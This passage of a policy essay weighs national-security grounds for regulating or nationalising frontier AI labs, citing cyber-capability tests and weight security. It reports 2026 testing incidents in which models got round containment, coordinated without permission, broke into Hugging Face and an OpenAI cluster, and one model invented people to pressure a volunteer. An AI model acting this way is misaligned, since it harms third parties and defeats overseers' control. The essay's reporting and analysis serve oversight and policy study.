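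In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the United States proposed instead that each member decide both whether its action was necessary and whether one of the circumstances existed. A panel would only note that the member had invoked the security exception. The United States argues that litigation is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it thinks essential. The Biden administration proposed something similar in 2024, but it also emphasised a way for countries harmed by a security measure to seek rebalancing, as the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) points out. Members agreed on relatively little at the March 2026 ministerial meeting, where the United States pressed its case, according to Policy Interns' *Wishing to Overhaul American-Led WTO Reform Post-MC14* (2026).

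The American argument shows that rulings may be hard to enforce, but it is not evidence that governments' security claims are sound. If every member judged its own case, any of them could protect an industry by invoking national security. On the panel's reading, the exception would easily cover a ban on selling AI chips to a foreign army, but not a tariff meant only to win customers for domestic chipmakers.

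Article XXI governs trade between countries, so an American lab could not use it to challenge an order from its own government. The panel's rule about explanation would still make sense in domestic policy.

### Whom the race argument serves

AI companies have used the security argument themselves, usually to ask for less regulation. Sitaraman and Pascal summarise their argument in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a Vanderbilt University paper: the United States is competing with China and depends on its leading companies to win, so anything that restrains them will make it lose. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks made a similar case in May 2026 when they opposed a 90-day review of new models.

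Sitaraman and Pascal agree that AI matters for defence, intelligence and economic competition, but disagree that the country should therefore rely on a few dominant companies without rules to keep the market competitive. The same concern about China leads them to favour a much larger role for the state. They want the government to own data centres, develop its own models, and regulate private AI firms somewhat as it regulates utilities.

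In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that the companies' position of sacrificing regulation for speed makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down a great deal, and the lead adds more to security than the missing safeguards take away. Abiri rejects all three premises. Against the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

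Those figures are from 2025, and even a short lead can be useful. A few months with a powerful hacking model could let defenders repair their software before attackers have anything as good. Abiri's point is a stronger objection to giving up safeguards permanently than to seeking a temporary head start. The evidence on the second premise is thinner, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a licensing system for AI models might work quite differently. The third premise depends on how dangerous the models are and whether regulation would reduce the danger.

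Abiri also argues that the race argument persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. That may be true, but a self-interested claim can still be correct. Their self-interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't benefit from the claim. Officials deserve the same scrutiny, because a security threat can bring their agencies money and power. So do companies that call for strict rules, which they may be able to afford more easily than smaller competitors can.

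### The four conditions

An argument for intervention on national security grounds needs four premises:

1. **There is a grave threat.** Attack or coercion could do the country serious harm, and officials can explain how.
2. **Private action falls short.** The companies cannot meet the threat, or have too little reason to.
3. **The state can do better.** It has the knowledge and staff to reduce the danger without creating a worse one.
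4. **No milder measure would serve.** Anything less intrusive would leave too much of the danger in place.

The argument fails if any one of them is false. If the first is false, a government has no reason to use security powers, though it may have other reasons to act. If companies are already dealing with the threat, intervention adds little. If the state would handle the threat worse than the companies do, it should not take over, however serious the danger. And if a milder measure would work, the stronger one imposes unnecessary burdens.

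The four conditions do not require certainty. This matters because a government might have to act before it can establish all four, particularly if the harm would be irreversible. A 5% chance of a very large disaster can be a grave threat, and a short pause while officials investigate is one of the milder measures. More drastic action should require stronger evidence. Asking a supplier to meet a security standard needs much less justification than seizing the company.

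The theft of weapon designs is an easy case. Suppose a foreign intelligence service tries to steal missile plans from a private contractor. The threat is grave because the plans could help an enemy kill people, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. The contractor would bear only a small part of the harm, and it cannot match a foreign state's spies on its own. The government can help because it has counterintelligence officers and can investigate the contractor's staff before they see secret material. This supports imposing compulsory security rules, as the United States already does on contractors that handle classified information, rather than nationalising the contractor, because the rules are milder.

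Lost market share is a much more doubtful case. Suppose an American AI company loses a third of its customers to a cheaper Chinese model. Its shareholders are worse off, but nobody has attacked or coerced the country. The company also has a strong reason to respond, because it bears the loss itself. Supporters of intervention could argue that lower revenue would mean less research and eventually a weaker military. They would have to show that the research matters to defence, that other American companies would not do it, and that the government could not pay for it directly.

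A more specific claim about the same model might establish a national security risk. If its developer had hidden a flaw in it that let outsiders read users' files, government offices that adopted it would be exposed to spying. Officials could address that risk by banning the model from government computers, even if the American company won back no customers.

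## Which dangers AI companies leave uncovered

For AI developers, the first two of the four conditions depend on how much harm people could do with a frontier model, or the model could do unprompted, and how much of that harm the companies would prevent without government pressure. Two influential works argue that the danger is grave and that the companies' safeguards are inadequate. They describe similar threats but recommend different government responses.

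### The case for treating the labs as a security problem

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* that AI will soon be able to do AI research, and that the resulting systems will decide military competition. Its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, warns that a state that stole a finished model's weights would immediately catch up on years of work and spending. If the stolen model could do AI research, that state could use it to build better models, and the United States would lose any lead it had.

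In the short run, Aschenbrenner was even more worried about research methods leaking. Thousands of people at the labs knew the most important ones, and the labs did almost no background checks. Competition also discouraged any lab from tightening its security alone, because it would fall behind if strict security slowed its research by 10%. If every American lab adopted strict security, the country would keep 90% of its pace and stop leaking its results.

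Companies could prevent some theft themselves. Aschenbrenner pointed out that trading firms keep secrets an employee could pass on in an hour's conversation, and thought AI labs could do as well against routine industrial espionage, but not against a state that made theft its top priority. An unnamed security expert he cited estimated that China would probably get the weights even after an all-out private effort, and that only something close to a government project could bring the probability below 10%. Outsiders cannot check that estimate, but the reasons behind it are plausible. A company cannot threaten leakers with prison, and it knows much less than an intelligence agency about how foreign spies work. In a June 2024 interview quoted in *Control Plane*, Aschenbrenner said he expected the outcome to look like a joint venture between labs, cloud providers and the government.

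*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) identifies three threats: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. They think attackers have the advantage over defenders in the areas that matter most. An engineered virus would spread long before anyone had a cure, and operators of power grids and water systems may leave software flaws unrepaired for years because they cannot switch the systems off to fix them. Their example of lost control is a lab that runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times faster than a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the lab would fit a decade of development into a year, and people might be unable to follow what the systems were doing. A government afraid of losing to a rival might accept that risk.

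They nevertheless reject a single government project, a hands-off policy and a voluntary halt. China could see the government project's site by satellite and would be more likely to sabotage it than to wait for the United States to dominate the world. They want states to deter reckless projects by threatening sabotage, and to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if data centres became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival's only remaining threat would be a missile strike. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that by describing AI as a matter of national survival, Aschenbrenner helps create the dangerous race he claims only to describe. These are good reasons to choose remedies carefully, but they don't reduce the danger of a stolen model.

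### What attackers can do with a model

Anthropic detected one of the best-documented attacks in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, they spent a few minutes on review after the model had worked for hours.

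The group broke into only a handful of its targets. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of how much of the work Claude did. It doesn't measure how much of the skill Claude supplied, since people had built the system that directed it. The campaign is better evidence that AI saves skilled attackers labour than that it enables beginners to carry out espionage.

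Government tests allow a more direct comparison between models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes results from a simulated attack on a company network, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in March 2026. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack, and defenders could detect the models' activity fairly easily.

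Other models soon went further. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length of time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's estimate the previous November was a doubling every 8 months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A later version of Mythos Preview solved one of AISI's simulated networks in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

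In July 2026 the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot was about to release with open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to attack, and on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser.

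| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |
| Browser flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the figures show what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. The simulated network also had no active defenders, included a deliberate attack route, and gave the model initial access. A model that completes the test can attack a small, badly defended company, but the test does not show that it could shut down a well-guarded power grid.

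Woodward and Rogoyski emphasise that ordinary security failures still explain most successful break-ins. The AI-assisted campaigns they reviewed relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, by New Zealand's NCSC, calls effective security controls the best line of defence. A government might therefore prevent more damage by making infrastructure operators fix such weaknesses than by supervising AI labs.

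That is a strong argument about where to spend money first. It is weaker evidence that the threat is small, because cheap automated attacks make every neglected weakness more dangerous, and models may find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Good habits also offer little protection against previously unknown flaws, several of which OpenAI's models exploited when they broke into another company in July 2026.

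The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some models without safeguards outperform experts on written virology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without help from AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant.

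So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025 and did not include trained biologists, who might gain more from the same advice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biology among seven areas where the company disrupted misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. This is evidence that people try, but not that they would have succeeded. The case for intervention currently depends mostly on how many people an engineered epidemic could kill, and it supports testing and monitoring much better than a government takeover.

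### How well companies protect model weights

When RAND published its five levels of security in 2024, the labs were far from able to keep out a capable state. Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security of any lab, placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. There was less evidence of actual theft. Aschenbrenner's main example was the arrest of a Chinese national over AI code taken from Google, and even he thought stealing the models of 2024 would not matter much.

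The labs have since done more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort that began in April 2026 and took priority over other work, including research. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

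Anthropic's security effort is evidence against the claim that no company will slow down for security. But Anthropic started it because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and by then it already had a model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The measures it lists make theft harder, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much, and they fall well short of the isolated data centres, security clearances and constant government testing that Aschenbrenner thought necessary against a determined state.

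A lab also depends on the security of its partners. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates models for several labs, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and searched its public systems for weaknesses in May. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Hardware is another weak point that a lab cannot fully check for itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that components from existing supply chains could carry hidden Chinese sabotage devices into American data centres.

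Open-weight models may make this protection less useful. If a Chinese lab will soon publish a similar model, a thief gains little by stealing one, and preventing the theft only delays the danger to the public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models it tested in 2026 had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

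AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, since nobody can undo an open release. A secret theft would be worse than a delayed public release in one respect, because defenders would not know that an enemy had the model. But protection that preserves a lead for only a few months justifies less spending and intrusion than protection that preserves one for years.

Open models are also useful for defence. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, it first asked two Claude models for help. They refused because their safeguards treated studying an attack much like launching one, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Hugging Face then used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later argued for "broad access to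 AI for every defender", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Delangue had a commercial reason to say this, because Hugging Face earns its money from open models, but restricting models did hinder a defender in this case.

### The testing incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face began as an OpenAI test of how well several models could hack. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. They got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet, worked together without permission, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test, though no person had told them to attack the company.

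OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several missed chances to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, one team saw models communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not understand how serious this was, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm. By then the models had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so a lab now has to protect its systems from its own models as well as spies.

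In response to the news, Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. This first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a set, and a fourth incident emerged in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In all four incidents, an outside testing company had told the models they had no internet access, then connected them to the internet by mistake.

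Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that the same testing company, Irregular, ran the tests behind the incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta. So one supplier's mistake exposed outsiders to models from several labs.

AISI had an incident of its own in July, during tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access and switched off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model invented people online to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

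Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying such models have "gone rogue". In their view, the models did what their operators had asked, which was to find a way through a computer system, and the operators failed to contain them. If so, the incidents are a problem of ordinary safety management that any competent organisation could fix by isolating its tests, without help from a security agency.

Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation, but revised it in September after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up, and admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they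 had done.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic believes, probably rightly, that good isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. But isolation would not have made the models less reckless, and recklessness matters more as companies give models wider access to real systems.

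The incidents show that a developer can accidentally expose strangers to a security risk and fail to notice for weeks or months. They caused limited damage, and the companies had removed safeguards that their products normally have. They do not show that a model has tried to seize power or that people cannot shut one down.

### Competition, publicity and liability

A company under competitive pressure may test less than it thinks wise. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and that tasks a model could cheat on made misbehaviour more likely. It then stopped changing its tasks for about a month to repair the process, and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. Like the unopposed requests of OpenAI's safety committee, this pause suggests that a company can put safety ahead of speed, at least when the delay is short.

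Longer delays are harder for a company to make alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for an industry-wide slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the proposal. Trump, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed new regulation, arguing among other things that companies could regulate themselves. Some smaller developers feared that more rules would make it harder for them to compete. That might benefit the large labs, but their call for a slowdown also fits the problem Aschenbrenner described, in which each company would accept a burden if its competitors had to bear it too.

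AI companies can also gain from sounding dangerous, because a model that frightens governments looks powerful. Woodward and Rogoyski say that labs that need huge investment mix product announcements with alarming claims about what their models can do. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt after the testing incidents.

This is a good reason to give less weight to a company's account when nobody else can check it, as with much of the 2025 espionage report, but it is a poor explanation of the evidence as a whole. British and American officials tested the models themselves, and Hugging Face discovered its break-in before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Some companies also kept quiet about incidents, which they would have had no reason to do if they wanted to advertise their models' powers. Google did not announce its three incidents until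 the Wall Street Journal reported them, and said it had not needed to because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which its agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites, only after Reuters made it public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

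Liability could correct some of these failures without security powers. Hugging Face could identify the company whose models had attacked it, and that company can afford to pay. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, thinks a victim's complaint could lead to criminal charges. The prospect of damages or prosecution gives a developer a strong reason to isolate its tests. Liability would do much less to prevent a catastrophe that terrorists caused with a stolen model, because it works poorly at that scale.

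Ordinary regulation could also require companies to report incidents and let outsiders investigate them. METR documented 44 incidents of AI agents acting against their users' intentions at major developers, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. Requiring every frontier lab to do the same would deal with companies that stay silent, without changing who owns them or who makes their daily decisions. It would add little protection against a foreign intelligence service, the danger a company is least able to meet alone.

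## Whether the state would do better than the companies

Unlike AI companies, a government can protect secrets with intelligence agencies and criminal law. It could use them to guard private labs, or it could take over the research and run it. Most supporters of a takeover argue that the government would do better than the companies. The fourth condition requires them to show that guarding and regulating private labs would not be enough, and few try to do so.

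### The case for public control

In March 2026, while OpenAI was renegotiating its terms with the Pentagon, Sam Altman answered questions online about AI and the government. He said he had long thought it might be better for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Futurism reported that he did not expect this on the current course. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) quotes him as "terrified" of AI companies that act as if they had more power than the government.

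Altman had a commercial interest in pleasing a customer, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. Frontier AI may change who holds military and economic power, and voters can remove a government but not a company's founders. That accountability works only if voters, legislators and judges can see what the government is doing, and they would see little of a secret project. Altman himself called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

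Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that if investors decide the two companies will never earn enough, Congress should turn their research teams into national laboratories and run their data centres like water or electricity utilities. The laboratories would take no advertising money, train only on licensed data, and stop duplicating each other's enormous training runs.

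The collapse that Schneier and Sanders describe has not happened, and Anthropic's record share sale in November suggests that investors expect the opposite. If it did happen, the government could buy the companies cheaply, but commercial failure is not a security threat. They also want the most important models to be open and transparent. If that meant publishing the weights, it would defeat the security argument for a takeover. They point to public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which are better evidence for adding a public lab than for seizing private ones.

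The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to nationalize the AI companies without waiting for a collapse. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. When readers took this for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He sees nationalization as a matter of sovereignty and wants to use the Defense Production Act, but the Act no longer allows seizure and the Constitution requires compensation.

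Ackerman complains that outsiders cannot tell whether the labs are building something catastrophic or exaggerating to attract investors. That is a serious problem, but inspectors could do much to solve it without the state owning the labs. He also worries that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, and confiscation would hand the models to that state.

The security case for a government project is more direct. Belfield writes that protecting many government sites against a hostile state means staff work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones, and officials ask about their finances, drug use and sex lives before clearing them. Some sites exclude foreign citizens, which a private American employer generally may not do unless the government requires it. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and drive people away, so a company is unlikely to adopt them on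 its own.

A single project would also have less reason to cut corners on safety. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that such a project could set one threshold for stopping work without fearing that a less careful American lab would overtake it. Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards in that situation.

The research organisation Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it looks. Its rough research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, points out that teams inside one project can race each other too. Competing companies also have reasons to examine each other's models and publish safety research, and regulation could restrain the worst of the competition.

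A single government project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. It might gain a longer lead by pooling the labs' chips, and then use some of that lead to work on safety. But it might also become bureaucratic, and China could respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal the results or blockading Taiwan. An American government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would also find it hard to announce a pause.

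### Lost talent and political control

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the United States would lose its lead in AI if it nationalised the companies. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), a summary of his March column, he argues that private companies built the strongest models even in China, where the state is far more powerful. Leading researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record with advanced software.

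Schneier and Sanders would put the researchers on civil-service pay and let the dissatisfied ones leave. That might work after a market collapse, when other labs had little to offer them. In the market of late 2026, the government could end up with the weights of today's models but lose the people who could build the next ones.

China offers some evidence that the worry about talent is justified. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that Beijing could compel its labs much more easily than Washington could, yet its policy documents stress recruitment, better pay and support for private firms. The article argues that a nationalised Chinese lab could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power if its best researchers left and its managers spent their time reporting to officials.

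Cowen's objection is weaker against a project run by contractors, because they could keep paying market salaries. It also assumes that the country wants speed. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome a slower project if China slowed down too.

In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer is more concerned about political control. People use AI models to learn about politics and current events, so whoever sets a model's rules can influence what they read. Thierer points to Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night hosts' remarks about Trump. Officials who ran the leading models could change the answers without threatening anyone. Private owners can slant their models too, but customers can compare the answers with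 a competitor's and switch.

Thierer also uses the history of airline regulation. The economist Alfred Kahn observed that regulators responsible for an industry's performance tend to confuse the public interest with the interests of existing companies. He headed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, and helped dismantle it. The airlines were private, so the example is a warning about licensing as well as nationalisation. But the United States kept certifying aircraft after it stopped setting fares, which shows that a regulator can check whether a product is safe without deciding who may compete or what they may charge.

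### Concentrated power

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Leaders who want to seize a country have normally needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse to help. AI systems that could do those people's work would let a small group seize power with far fewer of them.

Competition between labs makes it harder for a lab's leaders to misuse its models. A lab has to sell its best models to keep up with its competitors, so people outside the lab soon have similar abilities. Its competitors also employ experts who could spot misconduct and would have a reason to expose it. A single project could keep its strongest models to itself. Its leaders could also more easily give a model a secret loyalty by training it to serve them while it appears to serve the public.

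Private labs already concentrate a good deal of power, and their founders could try something similar, but the government could arrest them. If the plotters ran the government's own project, the officials who should stop them might be taking part.

A government could limit its project to training and testing basic models and let many companies adapt and sell them. It could also bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. Forethought doubts that such limits would last, because a project without competitors could drop them and still keep its customers.

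This judgement depends partly on how likely other disasters are. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of doom from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. They accept that a higher estimate could change their answer, but it would do so only if a single project were also more careful than several regulated ones.

A state could also use AI to abuse its power over other countries. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He cites the Vietnam War and thinks the United States might behave worse with fewer constraints. Elections offer limited protection against this because most of the victims would have no vote.

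Foreign governments would react before they saw how the United States behaved. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already regard Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the presence of its engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit the state. American analysts often describe China's labs as effectively nationalised. Each government can therefore see the other's regulations as military preparation and tighten its own control in response.

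Measures much milder than nationalisation have already aroused this suspicion, so avoiding nationalisation would not end it. But a national project would make the suspicion much harder to dispel and would give China a single target to sabotage, as *Superintelligence Strategy* warned.

### Safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. The paper proposes seven features to make a centralised project safer if the government creates one.

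| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever they scale up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability |
| Pauses | Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run, but longer stops need approval from more senior people |
| Board | Civilian experts, with legal powers from Congress, approve or forbid larger training runs and new internal uses of models |
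| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the project's safety practices, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage |
| Geopolitics division | Staff track rival projects and plan for military threats, theft of weights and internal power grabs |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are keeping to an agreement on AI |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do in research, and oversight increases as they speed up the work |

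Before each main stage of development, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models far more advanced than those of 2025, so the project would probably have to pause.

These rules would deal well with a project that ignored its own engineers. Staff could appeal to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. The rules would not make it easier to hire researchers, and the pauses would slow the project further. The verification work might reassure China, but only if both countries wanted an agreement.

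Hastings-Woodhouse sets aside the risks of concentrated power. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, not whether the government should use it against a foreign country or its own citizens. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president nominate the board's members and the Senate confirm them, roughly as with US nuclear safety boards. A president who wanted to misuse the project would then have some influence over the board, which is the main check on it. Whistleblower protections and a plan for dealing with power grabs would help if someone outside the project could act on a warning.

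### What the nuclear precedent supports

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a government AI project. It shows that a government can direct difficult research quickly, but also that a secret programme may receive little oversight. Belfield notes that officials put much of the project's money in an account they hid from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president. A panel of four physicists advised on the use of the bomb, but their advice was not binding, and many of the project's scientists disagreed with it.

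The Manhattan Project's secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from learning how the atomic bomb worked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed British security checks, was one of several people who gave the Soviets information. Strict controls can reduce the risk of espionage, but a large project still has to trust many people.

After the war, Congress gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission a near-monopoly over nuclear technology. In 1954 it allowed private companies to build and own reactors under licence, and in 1957 it limited their liability for accidents because insurers would not cover the whole risk. The commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress ended that conflict of interest in 1974 by creating a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

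The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fails in several ways. The Manhattan Project did not have to take over an existing commercial bomb industry. It also had a definite goal, while AI companies keep releasing better models and no single test would show that the work was complete. Bomb material is scarce and hard to produce, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them in minutes. Reactor fuel usually needs further processing before it can go into a weapon, but the same AI model can repair software for one customer and attack software for another.

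The licensing of private reactors is therefore a better guide than the bomb project, although nuclear power moved from state monopoly to private ownership rather than the reverse. The government could impose safety rules on reactors it did not own. The history also suggests that whoever builds frontier models should not be the only one who checks them, so a government lab would need an independent regulator as much as a private lab does.

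### One project or four: an illustration

Suppose, using invented figures, that four labs each face an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year. The chance that all four avoid theft is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 34%. A single project would lower the overall risk if its own yearly risk was below 34%. Even a 30% risk, three times that of each lab, would be a slight improvement.

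The result depends heavily on the labs' risks being independent. Labs share cloud providers, software and outside testers, so one weakness could expose them all. In the extreme case, where either all four lose their weights or none does, the chance of a theft is only 10%, and a single project would be an improvement only if it were more secure than each existing lab. The risk of theft below which a single project would be an improvement probably lies between 10% and 34%.

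The calculation also depends on attackers behaving the same way after the merger. Forethought expects them to try harder and perhaps earlier, since one break-in would give them the country's best work. A project that employed more people than the four labs together would have more potential spies.

The government could secure the four labs instead. If it cut the yearly risk of theft at each from 10% to 3%, the chance of at least one theft in a year would fall to about 11%. A single project would then do better only if its own risk were below 11%. Davidson and Hadshar see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several labs, though they say they are not security experts.

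The sum leaves out misuse by the project's own leaders, who would not need to steal the models. Suppose that centralising cut the yearly risk of theft from 34% to 10%, but raised the risk of serious misuse by the leaders from 0.5% to 2%. The risk of theft would fall by 24 percentage points and the risk of misuse would rise by 1.5, so the project would do more harm than good if misuse was more than about 16 times as damaging as theft. Misuse could be that much worse, because open models might catch up with a stolen one within months, while a dictatorship with loyal AI systems could last for generations.

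### Milder measures

A law on AI incidents could give officials much of the information they would get from running a lab. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes one based on the rules for nuclear plants, aviation and research on dangerous microbes. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a national security case arguing that the model poses no unacceptable danger. The company might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a programmer without security training to find and exploit software flaws.

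Any event that weakened one of these claims would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. The company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and the company's records, and require all relevant developers to correct the weakness. That last power makes the proposal much stronger than a rule that only requires reporting.

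Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. If the law had also covered internal use, OpenAI would have had to report the first warning signs in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Regulators could then have told other labs to check their own tests.

The scheme would work badly if companies could write cases too vague for any event to contradict, so the agency would need to review the cases in advance. The scheme also could not make a company report a theft that nobody had noticed.

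Licensing could help prevent thefts. Belfield proposes that the government first require developers to report their largest training runs, then to assess the risks, and eventually to get approval before they start. These rules would apply before release, when a thief could already take the model. Auditors could look for hidden training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with one. The government could deny advanced chips to companies that broke the rules.

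A licence could also require all labs to meet the same security standard, and intelligence agencies could help them do so. No company would then fall behind an American competitor because it protected its models properly. The regulator would need skilled staff, but far fewer than a government would need to build frontier models itself.

The federal government had tried neither measure by December 2026, so a takeover did not meet the fourth condition. Supporters of a takeover could reply that if milder measures failed, it might be too late for stronger ones. That is a good reason to introduce the milder measures soon and include an emergency power to stop a model. It is a weaker reason to seize companies first, because a takeover would take time and could disrupt the labs' security while managers and staff changed.

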